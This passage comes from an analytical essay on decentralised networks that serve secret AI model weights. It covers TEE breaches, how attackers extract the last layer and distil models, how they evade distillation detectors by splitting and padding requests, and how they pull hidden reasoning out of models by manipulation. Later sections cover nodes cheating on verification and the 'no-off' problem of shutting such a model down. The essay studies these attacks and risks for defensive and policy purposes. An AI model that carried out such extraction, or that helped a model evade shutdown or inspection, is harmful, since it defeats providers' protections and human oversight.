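Darkbloom does the same on Macs, which don't have a server-style TEE. Eigen Labs relies on macOS to block debuggers and stop the Mac's owner from inspecting the program's memory, and on a key inside Apple's secure hardware to identify the machine. The essay from Ritual says this barrier is about as strong as a hardened Linux container, a software boundary that the essay's author clearly wouldn't trust to protect a billion dollars. The approach is attractive because ordinary people own Macs. If it could also keep weights secret, a network would not need data centres. Eigen Labs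 calls the service a public alpha and promises to keep prompts private, but it does not promise to keep models secret.

Large AI companies are moving towards private inference as well. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November it was testing the approach. OpenAI has weights to protect, but it chooses who runs its servers, so its success would be little evidence that the approach works on a network run by strangers.

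### The break-ins of November 2026

Two incidents that month showed how TEE services can fail in ordinary use without anyone touching a chip. Over several months, researchers at the security company Dragos had sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake passwords for cloud accounts. If somebody tried a password, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports signs of leaks at at least three providers.

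OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI hosts, removed three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says it also took 125 endpoints, each one model at one host, off its list of services that don't keep customers' data. Some of those removals were precautions. OpenRouter had not named the three hosts by 1 December, but Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of them.

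Phala runs only TEE-based services. Miller found that the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The TEE should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, but has sent none since 11 November.

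The other incident is more worrying for anyone with secret weights. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's TEE. NEAR serves its models with SGLang, an open-source program with powerful administrative functions, and had never set a password for those functions. A bug in NEAR's own software then let an outside request reach them. The hardware worked as designed throughout, but an outsider could control the program it protected. Code running there could normally read the weights as well as the prompts, so an attacker who owned no node might have obtained a closed model's full weights.

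Attestation makes this kind of mistake easier to find, because anyone can see which code a service is running and read it. Someone still has to review that code, though, and reviewers can miss flaws. The company teemoon had reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR's software since July. It noticed the missing password in August but missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. Miller also describes a weakness in the encryption at Venice, which resells access to such services. The weakness would let an insider read the answers, and four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed it.

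Miller knows of no bug bounty for these services and only one professional audit of the software behind them, which covered dstack in 2025. An audit costs very little compared with a $100 million training run, so a network with a valuable model could afford many. The network would have to repeat the audit with every update, because each new version has a new measurement, and whoever approves that measurement is deciding to trust the code with the weights.

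## Copying a model from the answers it sells

Even if a network never leaks a model's weights directly, a customer can use the model's answers to calculate some of the weights exactly, or to train another model that behaves in much the same way. Exact calculation has worked on one layer of some commercial models. Imitation is the bigger threat, because it can reproduce much of what a model does at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

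### Calculating the last layer

The last layer of a language model turns the final activations into one score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues copied this layer from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards.

The attack works because a model has far more tokens than activations. Suppose a tiny model has two activations, a and b, and three tokens with the scores a, b and a + b. A customer who gets the scores (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4) can see that the third is always the sum of the first two. This tells the customer how the scores depend on each other and that the model has only two activations. They can't tell whether the activations were a and b or, for example, a + b and a − b, because a different last layer could turn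 those into the same scores. The copy is exact except for an unknown matrix, much like a UPM transform. For a real model, the attacker collects the scores for slightly more prompts than the model has activations, and finds the pattern with singular value decomposition.

Commercial services didn't show customers the scores for every token. OpenAI's service gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers steer the model's wording by adding a bonus to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues added a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a fixed reference token. They then subtracted the bonus to get each token's score relative to the reference token.

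Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy the layers before the last one, because those layers contain non-linear steps. In the 65-billion-weight Llama from 2023, the last layer has 262 million weights (32,000 tokens times 8,192 activations), or 0.4% of the model. Someone who copied that layer would still have to train the rest.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested, among other fixes, refusing requests that use both the bonus and the probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. A network can avoid the problem by returning only text and offering no bonuses. Petals instead sends the final activations to the customer's own software, which calculates the scores. A network with secret weights would have to move that step to a node.

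### Training an imitator

Distillation works with nothing more than text. A typical attempt has four steps:

1. The imitator downloads an open-weight model, the student, which can already write and reason to some extent.
2. They send prompts to the model they want to copy, the teacher, and save its answers.
3. They train the student to predict each token of those answers from the tokens before it.
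4. They may also let the student attempt new tasks, ask the teacher to grade the results, and train the student to earn better grades.

Suppose the teacher's owner charges $10 per million answer tokens. Ten billion tokens then cost $100,000, a thousandth of the cost of a $100 million training run. Training a student with 100 billion weights on those tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations per pass, which costs $12,500 under the earlier assumptions, including $3 an hour for an H100. Three passes bring the total to $137,500, or $475,000 for a student ten times as large. Prompts, failed experiments and staff would add to that, but the imitator could spend ten times as much and still pay far less than the original cost.

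If the student were as good as the teacher, the excludability ratio would be about 0.001, however well the network protected its weights. Spread over 50 trillion tokens, the cost of imitation would add less than a cent per million tokens to the imitator's price. In the earlier pricing example, the imitator could charge barely more than $1, while the network would need to charge $4. Whether the network could charge the extra $3 would depend entirely on how much worse the imitation was.

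### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models). Together they got answers to more than 16 million requests from Claude, Anthropic's model, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They were mainly trying to copy Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

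The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning |
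| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Training data based on its own users' conversations |

Each of Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Moonshot and DeepSeek got realistic prompts by secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and saved answers for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from services that resell access to Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

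OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026 and aimed to extract reasoning OpenAI hides from customers. According to Anthropic, Google published a tracker of distillation attacks earlier that year. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies that had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including Google's Gemini. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

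That last claim is much harder to establish than the existence of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. The agencies also give odd dates. They say DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 early that year. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain part of the discrepancy.

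The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. OpenAI linked part of its case to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for this. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors over copied books. That may make Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place. The account numbers and techniques are detailed enough to make large-scale copying very likely, but how much it contributed to the finished models remains uncertain.

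### How close an imitator gets

An imitator can match the teacher's average performance in one field without giving the same answers, and may do much worse on tasks that the saved answers don't cover. But these gaps may be smaller than expected. Anthropic found that an imitator trained on a frontier model's answers can gain abilities in biology or hacking even if the answers contain little about those subjects, though the safeguards against misuse did not carry over. It also found large improvements from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

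OpenAI compared two groups of student models trained from the same base model, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). One group learned from a teacher model's exact reasoning, and the other from the summaries and final answers that customers normally see. The group trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes imitation less effective, but the comparison was between students, so it doesn't measure how far either group fell short of the teacher.

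The four-month gap that Epoch AI found between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough indication of how much distillation helps, since some of the accused companies are leading developers of open-weight models. The gap also reflects these companies' own research and the fact that they have fewer chips than their American rivals, so it is an imperfect measure. But it suggests that imitation helps a competitor follow closely without immediately making the original model worthless.

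Distillation can also hurt a network whose own model is not copied. If Alibaba or Moonshot distils a closed American model to improve a model it gives away, the network's exclusive model has a stronger free competitor. Chutes and Gonka benefit from such distillation because they serve models from several of the accused companies.

### Catching the customers who copy

A single distillation request usually looks harmless. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It traced such accounts to companies through their internet addresses, payment methods, timing and other records.

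Rate limits do little to stop someone with enough accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy software agent could send. If a network allowed each identity a million answer tokens a day, an imitator with 5,000 identities could collect 10 billion tokens in two days.

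In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker splits its requests among several clients. They used their own software, CerberusAI, to attack a small model that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker had 2,500 requests to send. A defence called PRADA checked each client's requests for unusual patterns, but only once that client had sent at least 50.

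| How the attacker sent the requests | Malicious requests caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| From one client | 46% | 100% |
| From 400 clients, with each judged separately | 0% | No correct alarms |
| From 400 clients, with all requests judged together | 83% | 100% |
| The same, but with 99% harmless requests mixed in | 99% | 1% |

PRADA, a defence against model copying, never began its analysis when the attacker split the requests among 400 clients, because each client sent only six or seven. Analysing all the requests together worked until the attacker added harmless traffic. When 1% of the requests were malicious, PRADA did no better than flagging every request. The test covered one old defence and one tiny image model, and a language-model provider can also read the prompts. But splitting requests among clients would affect any defence that acts only when a single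 customer looks suspicious.

Adding 99 harmless tokens for every useful one would raise the imitator's bill from $100,000 to $10 million. A reseller can avoid this cost because its paying customers provide the harmless traffic. Anthropic found a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

All this would be harder to detect on a decentralised network, which may have no central account records and may let customers pay anonymously. Under Long's scheme, a buyer could also collect single-use credentials from hundreds of trainers without leaving an obvious link between requests. Long's design also includes resale, whereas Anthropic bans accounts that resell access without authorisation.

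The network could analyse all prompts together, but either someone would have to see them or the analysis would have to run inside secure hardware. That is awkward for a service that promises private prompts. The network could also ask suspicious customers for identification, as Anthropic does. But Long wants access to require only an internet connection, and somebody would have to decide whom to refuse.

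### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI now show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the exact text. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so Anthropic also gives the customer a code that stands for the hidden text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn the codes back into reasoning. The operators in OpenAI's case also got the hidden text by manipulating the model, without breaking any encryption.

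Both companies have since tied the reasoning more closely to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system drops the reasoning that followed. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that extraction attempts in OpenAI's internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

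Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If an imitator had to buy 10 to 100 times as many answers to get the same data, the $100,000 bill would rise to between $1 million and $10 million, which would be an obstacle for a small company. However, Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, and imitators can still buy transcripts that others have saved.

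Some of this protection also disadvantages honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but Anthropic may still charge for legitimate requests it blocks. O’Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when an agent goes wrong.

In a decentralised network, the nodes can still see reasoning that is hidden from customers. Every token the model writes goes back through the first stage, so the owner of a first-stage node can record the prompt, the hidden reasoning and the answer. If the model wrote 10 trillion of the network's 50 trillion tokens and the first stage has 100 replicas, each replica processes 100 billion of these tokens on average, ten times as many as the imitator bought in the earlier example. An imitator running one of these replicas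 could record the tokens while the network paid it for processing them.

UPM transforms don't prevent this, because the first stage has to receive readable input. Secure hardware would stop node owners who can't break it. The network could also keep the first and last stages on trusted machines, as Pluralis did in its May run, but every answer would then depend on whoever owned those machines.

### Altered answers and higher prices

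The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on them learns less. The agencies also say that distillers already have systems for detecting such countermeasures. An honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing why. A decentralised network may also compare replicas to catch nodes that return wrong results. Every replica would then have to alter an answer in exactly the same way, or the network would flag the altered answers as wrong.

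Raising the price is even less promising. To make 10 billion tokens cost $10 million, a tenth of the cost of training, the network would have to charge $1,000 per million tokens, and no ordinary customer would pay that. A surcharge for heavy users fails if the imitator has many identities. Limiting the total supply of credentials wouldn't help either, because the imitator needs only 0.02% of the 50 trillion tokens that the network hopes to sell.

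According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Long's single-use credentials would at least remove that saving, because the companies would have to pay for every request.

### Why central providers can live with the leak

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are also exposed to distillation and still have plenty of paying customers, which suggests that selling access to a model can be worthwhile despite it. An imitator can start only once the original model is available, then has to collect answers and train a copy, and must repeat the work when a better model comes out. In the meantime, customers who want the best model will pay for it. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation, so these companies may have to keep relying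 on their lead over imitators.

A network may find it harder than a company to stay ahead of copies. A company can move its customers to a new model every few months and doesn't have to recover the whole training cost from any one model. Under Long's scheme, the trainers of each model own shares in that model, so a successor with different trainers would be a competitor. A company can also ban accounts and share evidence with other companies. Long wrote in 2024 that central providers protect their revenue with private weights, licences and technical measures against distillation. He offered unextractable weights as the network's equivalent, but they replace only the private weights.

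Keeping weights secret is still worthwhile, because an exact copy matches the original immediately, without training, while an imitation takes time and is probably worse. But distillation limits how much a network gains from making theft more expensive. A rival who can get an equally good model for $10 million, or a slightly worse one for a few hundred thousand dollars, may well prefer the imitation, and raising the cost of theft to $60 million would not stop them.

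## Checking and controlling a model that nobody can inspect

A network that hides its weights from thieves also hides them from customers, safety researchers and regulators. Customers pay for a particular model but receive only text, and a node owner can cut costs and earn more by running a smaller model, storing the weights at lower precision or returning junk.

Quality already varies among companies that host open-weight models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of hosts serving Kimi K2, some of which scored only 61% to 72% for similarity to a reference version in how the model used software tools. Either fraud or a bug can lower quality. One bug in Anthropic's own service made its answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed. A customer who suspects the host of an open-weight model can download the weights and compare, but customers of a secret model can't, so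 the network has to do the checking for them.

### Spot checks and deposits

The simplest check is to repeat a random sample of the work on another machine. Each node puts down a deposit, D, which the network takes if a check finds fraud. Suppose the network checks a share q of requests, and cheating on one request saves the node g:

1. With probability 1 − q, nobody checks and the node keeps g.
2. With probability q, a check catches the fraud. The node gains nothing and loses D.
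3. The node's expected profit is (1 − q)g − qD, so fraud loses money when qD > (1 − q)g.

If g is 1 cent and q is 1%, D must be more than 99 cents. At the earlier price of $4 per million tokens, 1 cent buys 2,500 tokens, so few nodes could save more than 1 cent on a short request.

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) assumes that the network pays for each answer immediately, so a cheater keeps the gain even after a failed check. The rule then becomes qD ≥ g, which makes the minimum deposit exactly $1.

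But a $1 deposit is enough only if the network acts promptly on each failed check. A node that the network expels right after its first failed check will have cheated on about 100 requests on average and gained about $1. If the network processes the results only once a day, a node with 10,000 daily requests can cheat on all of them and gain $100, so the deposit has to be larger than that.

If the network takes only part of the deposit, each penalty weakens the deterrent against further cheating. Suppose the deposit is $5 and the network takes 20% of whatever is left each time it finds fraud. The expected penalty starts at 1 cent per request, which cancels the gain from cheating. After one penalty, the deposit is down to $4 and the expected penalty to 0.8 cents, so cheating becomes profitable. Shang and colleagues estimate that persistent cheats could earn 1.5% to 8% more than honest operators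 on three existing services. Taking the whole deposit prevents this, but it also makes a false accusation much more expensive.

The checkers also need a reason to do their job. A checker who is paid a fixed fee per check can save money by approving everything, so Long suggests paying jackpots to those who find bad work.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling.

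Such differences can change which token the model picks, and one changed token affects everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers even though it always chose the most likely token.

A checker should therefore run the node's answer through the model and compare the calculations behind each token, rather than write a new answer and compare the two texts. This is often three to five times as fast as writing the tokens one by one, because the GPU processes them all together. Small numerical differences remain, so the network has to allow some tolerance.

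That tolerance can also make some cheating hard to detect. If an operator saves memory by storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, the resulting errors may look much like those from running the 16-bit weights on a different chip.

A network can avoid the problem by making everyone use the same software on the same type of chip. In *EigenAI* (2026), a committee settles disputes by repeating the request inside secure hardware and checking that every byte matches. Standardising the software and chips is much easier in a data centre than on a network of assorted home computers.

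### Fingerprints of activations

Prime Intellect, a company that builds decentralised AI networks, developed a compact way to compare calculations. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe how it works:

1. After every 32 tokens, the node finds the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones.
2. It packs their positions and values into a 258-byte fingerprint. Storing all the activations would take about 1,000 times as much space.
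3. A checker runs the same text through the model and compares its activations with the fingerprint. For 16-bit models, the checker accepts up to 38 mismatches in the values' rough size, and small differences in their finer digits.

| What the node did | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on a different GPU or with different software | At most 28 |
| Secretly told the model to praise tacos | At least 67 |
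| Secretly told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues set its limits partly from the same tests. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC, with its fixed limits, does not detect small changes in precision.

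A node can also write the answer with a model that needs less compute, then run the text through the right model to make the fingerprint. The fingerprint will pass because it shows only how the right model processes the text, whichever model wrote it. The node still has to run the right model, but this is faster than generating the answer with it because the model can process all the tokens together.

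Karvonen and colleagues prevent this by controlling the randomness. To pick a token, the software typically adds random noise to the model's scores and takes the highest total. If the node and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should pick the same token. In their tests, the two agreed on more than 98% of tokens. When an honest node disagrees with the checker, the two tokens' totals are usually nearly tied, while a different model produces larger gaps. The method distinguished 4-bit weights from the correct ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It was less sensitive when honest nodes used different GPUs.

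Even rare false alarms can be expensive for honest nodes. Suppose one in 1,000 checks of an honest node wrongly flags it as cheating. A node with 10,000 requests a day and a 1% checking rate faces 100 checks a day, so it would lose its $100 deposit about every ten days. If it earns 1 cent per request, the lost deposits would equal a tenth of its revenue. The network should therefore combine evidence from many answers before it takes a deposit.

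### Proofs that don't require the weights

Cryptographic proofs remove the need for a tolerance. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The node then proves that its answer came from those weights, and anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about them.

Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-weight Llama model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens.

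Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model without a proof. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says it processes about 111 tokens a second on an H100 for a Llama model with 400 billion weights. If the H100 costs $3 an hour, that is $7.50 per million tokens. But by default, each proof checks only one token of the answer.

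Proving every request would cost more than the $4 the network charges. Requiring proofs for a random 1% of requests would cut the cost to between 8 and 16 cents per million tokens, which the network could afford.

Both systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, which gives identical results on every machine. The network has to serve that version, which differs slightly from the original. Solberg's version of the Qwen model had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

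For a secret model, the proof must also hide the weights. FlashProve does this but Sable doesn't, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights. At 6.4 cents each, those proofs would cost only $1,280 to produce. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI* produces a proof in milliseconds, but each proof has to include some of the weights.

In a pipeline, each node would have to prove its own stage. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests proofs of randomly selected layers on models with up to 70 billion weights, though the largest test was run only once. *NanoZK* (2026) also works layer by layer, but its times for the small GPT-2 model are projections.

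### Where secrecy gets in the way

Without such proofs, anyone who checks a stage by recomputing it needs that stage's weights, so every extra checker is another person who could leak them. In *VeriLLM* (2025), for example, each checker recomputes an assigned part of the model.

Suppose a network with 32 stages and ten replicas adds two checkers to each stage, drawn from the same pool of nodes. Under the earlier assumptions, a thief with 2% of the nodes would then have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of collecting the whole model within a year, up from 1 in 86,000.

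A better option is to have existing replicas check each other's work, as Long and colleagues intend. No one else then has to hold the weights, and repeating 1% of the work adds only about 1% more computing. But Long and colleagues assume that the network has a reliable way to verify work and don't design one.

The transforms in a UPM leave little time for checks. In the earlier two-number example, the first stage produced (1, 3) before any transform and (−3, 1) after the first. A fingerprint that recorded the largest number as 3, in second place, would no longer match, even though the node had done the computation correctly. If a transform happens every 30 seconds, a replica has to repeat the work within that window, before the reference values expire. Saving the old weights and transforms for later checks would defeat the purpose of deleting them.

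The network could avoid stale reference values by rerunning the whole request through the pipeline later and comparing the final answers. But a thief can use such repeats to calculate a bridge matrix, and checking 1% of requests would make repeats routine.

Proofs are also hard to combine with transforms. Sable and FlashProve commit to fixed weights, so a UPM would need a new commitment after every transform and a proof that the new weights still compute the same function. Rounding the transformed weights to whole numbers again would probably change some answers.

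### The no-off problem

A company can shut down a dangerous model by switching off its servers, but a model on a decentralised network keeps running as long as enough nodes stay online to hold it. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his own proposal. The owners have a reason to keep the model running because they earn money from it, and a model that could influence people might persuade others to add machines.

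The model stops if it loses every replica of any one stage, so Long is too pessimistic in writing that all participants would have to agree to withdraw their computing power within a short time. If there are 32 stages with ten replicas of each, and governments shut down a random half of the machines at the same moment, the chance that at least one stage disappears is 1 − (1 − 0.5¹⁰)³², or about 3%. The chance rises to 60% if they shut down 70% of the machines, and to 97% if they shut down 80%.

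Unextractable weights would make such a shutdown harder to reverse, because old copies of the missing stage would no longer work with the other stages. The network would need a current backup of that stage or would have to retrain it. But if at least one replica of each stage survived, new nodes could copy the weights and restore the network.

Training is easier to disrupt. If the network relies on spot checks, an outsider could repeatedly join, contribute bad work and lose the deposits until the run failed. Long sees this as a possible emergency measure, but it would no longer work if verification were nearly perfect and took little compute. The remaining option might then be to physically cut the network's communications.

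The problem depends on how decentralised a network really is. Pluralis supplied so much of the computing power for its May run that it could have stopped the run on its own.

### Safeguards, open recipes and hidden weights

Long nevertheless argues that his approach reduces the overall risk from advanced AI. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. If nobody can extract the weights, any change has to go through the network, and many participants must agree to it. This is an advantage over open weights, but a company that keeps its weights private has it too. Preventing extraction also doesn't stop someone from distilling the model into a copy without the safeguards.

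Long also argues that a network can publish its training data and methods, which companies keep hidden. Researchers could then look for data planted to make the model misbehave. He goes too far in thinking this removes the whole category of risk from hidden dangerous behaviour, because knowing the training data doesn't reveal everything a model has learned from it, and a participant could still tamper with their own stage. Publishing the data and methods also makes it easier for anyone with enough money to train a version without safeguards.

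Long and colleagues are more cautious in the later paper on UPMs. They admit that UPMs "prevent the ability to inspect or disable model weights", and warn that this rules out safety evaluations and could help people host harmful services without fear of takedown or forensic analysis. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish test results.

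Outsiders could still test the model by asking it questions, so UPMs don't prevent every safety evaluation. But outsiders would lose the ability to look inside it. Researchers can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise signs of, say, deception in a model's activations. The transforms would change those activations, so a probe would be useless a few days after it was trained.

The network could solve this by transforming the probe along with the weights. Suppose a probe adds the two activations, so it gives 4 for (1, 3). After the quarter turn, the activations are (−3, 1), and the transformed probe multiplies them by −1 and 1 and adds the results, which still gives 4. So inspection is possible in principle, but only if the network cooperates. Even then, the owner of the node could read the probe or switch it off.

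Proofs could give regulators a narrower kind of oversight. Anthropic suggests these proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A zero-knowledge proof could also confirm that a network was serving the model that had passed its safety tests, without revealing the weights. If that model later turned out to be dangerous, regulators would still have to persuade its owners to give up the income from it, or find enough of their machines to shut it down.
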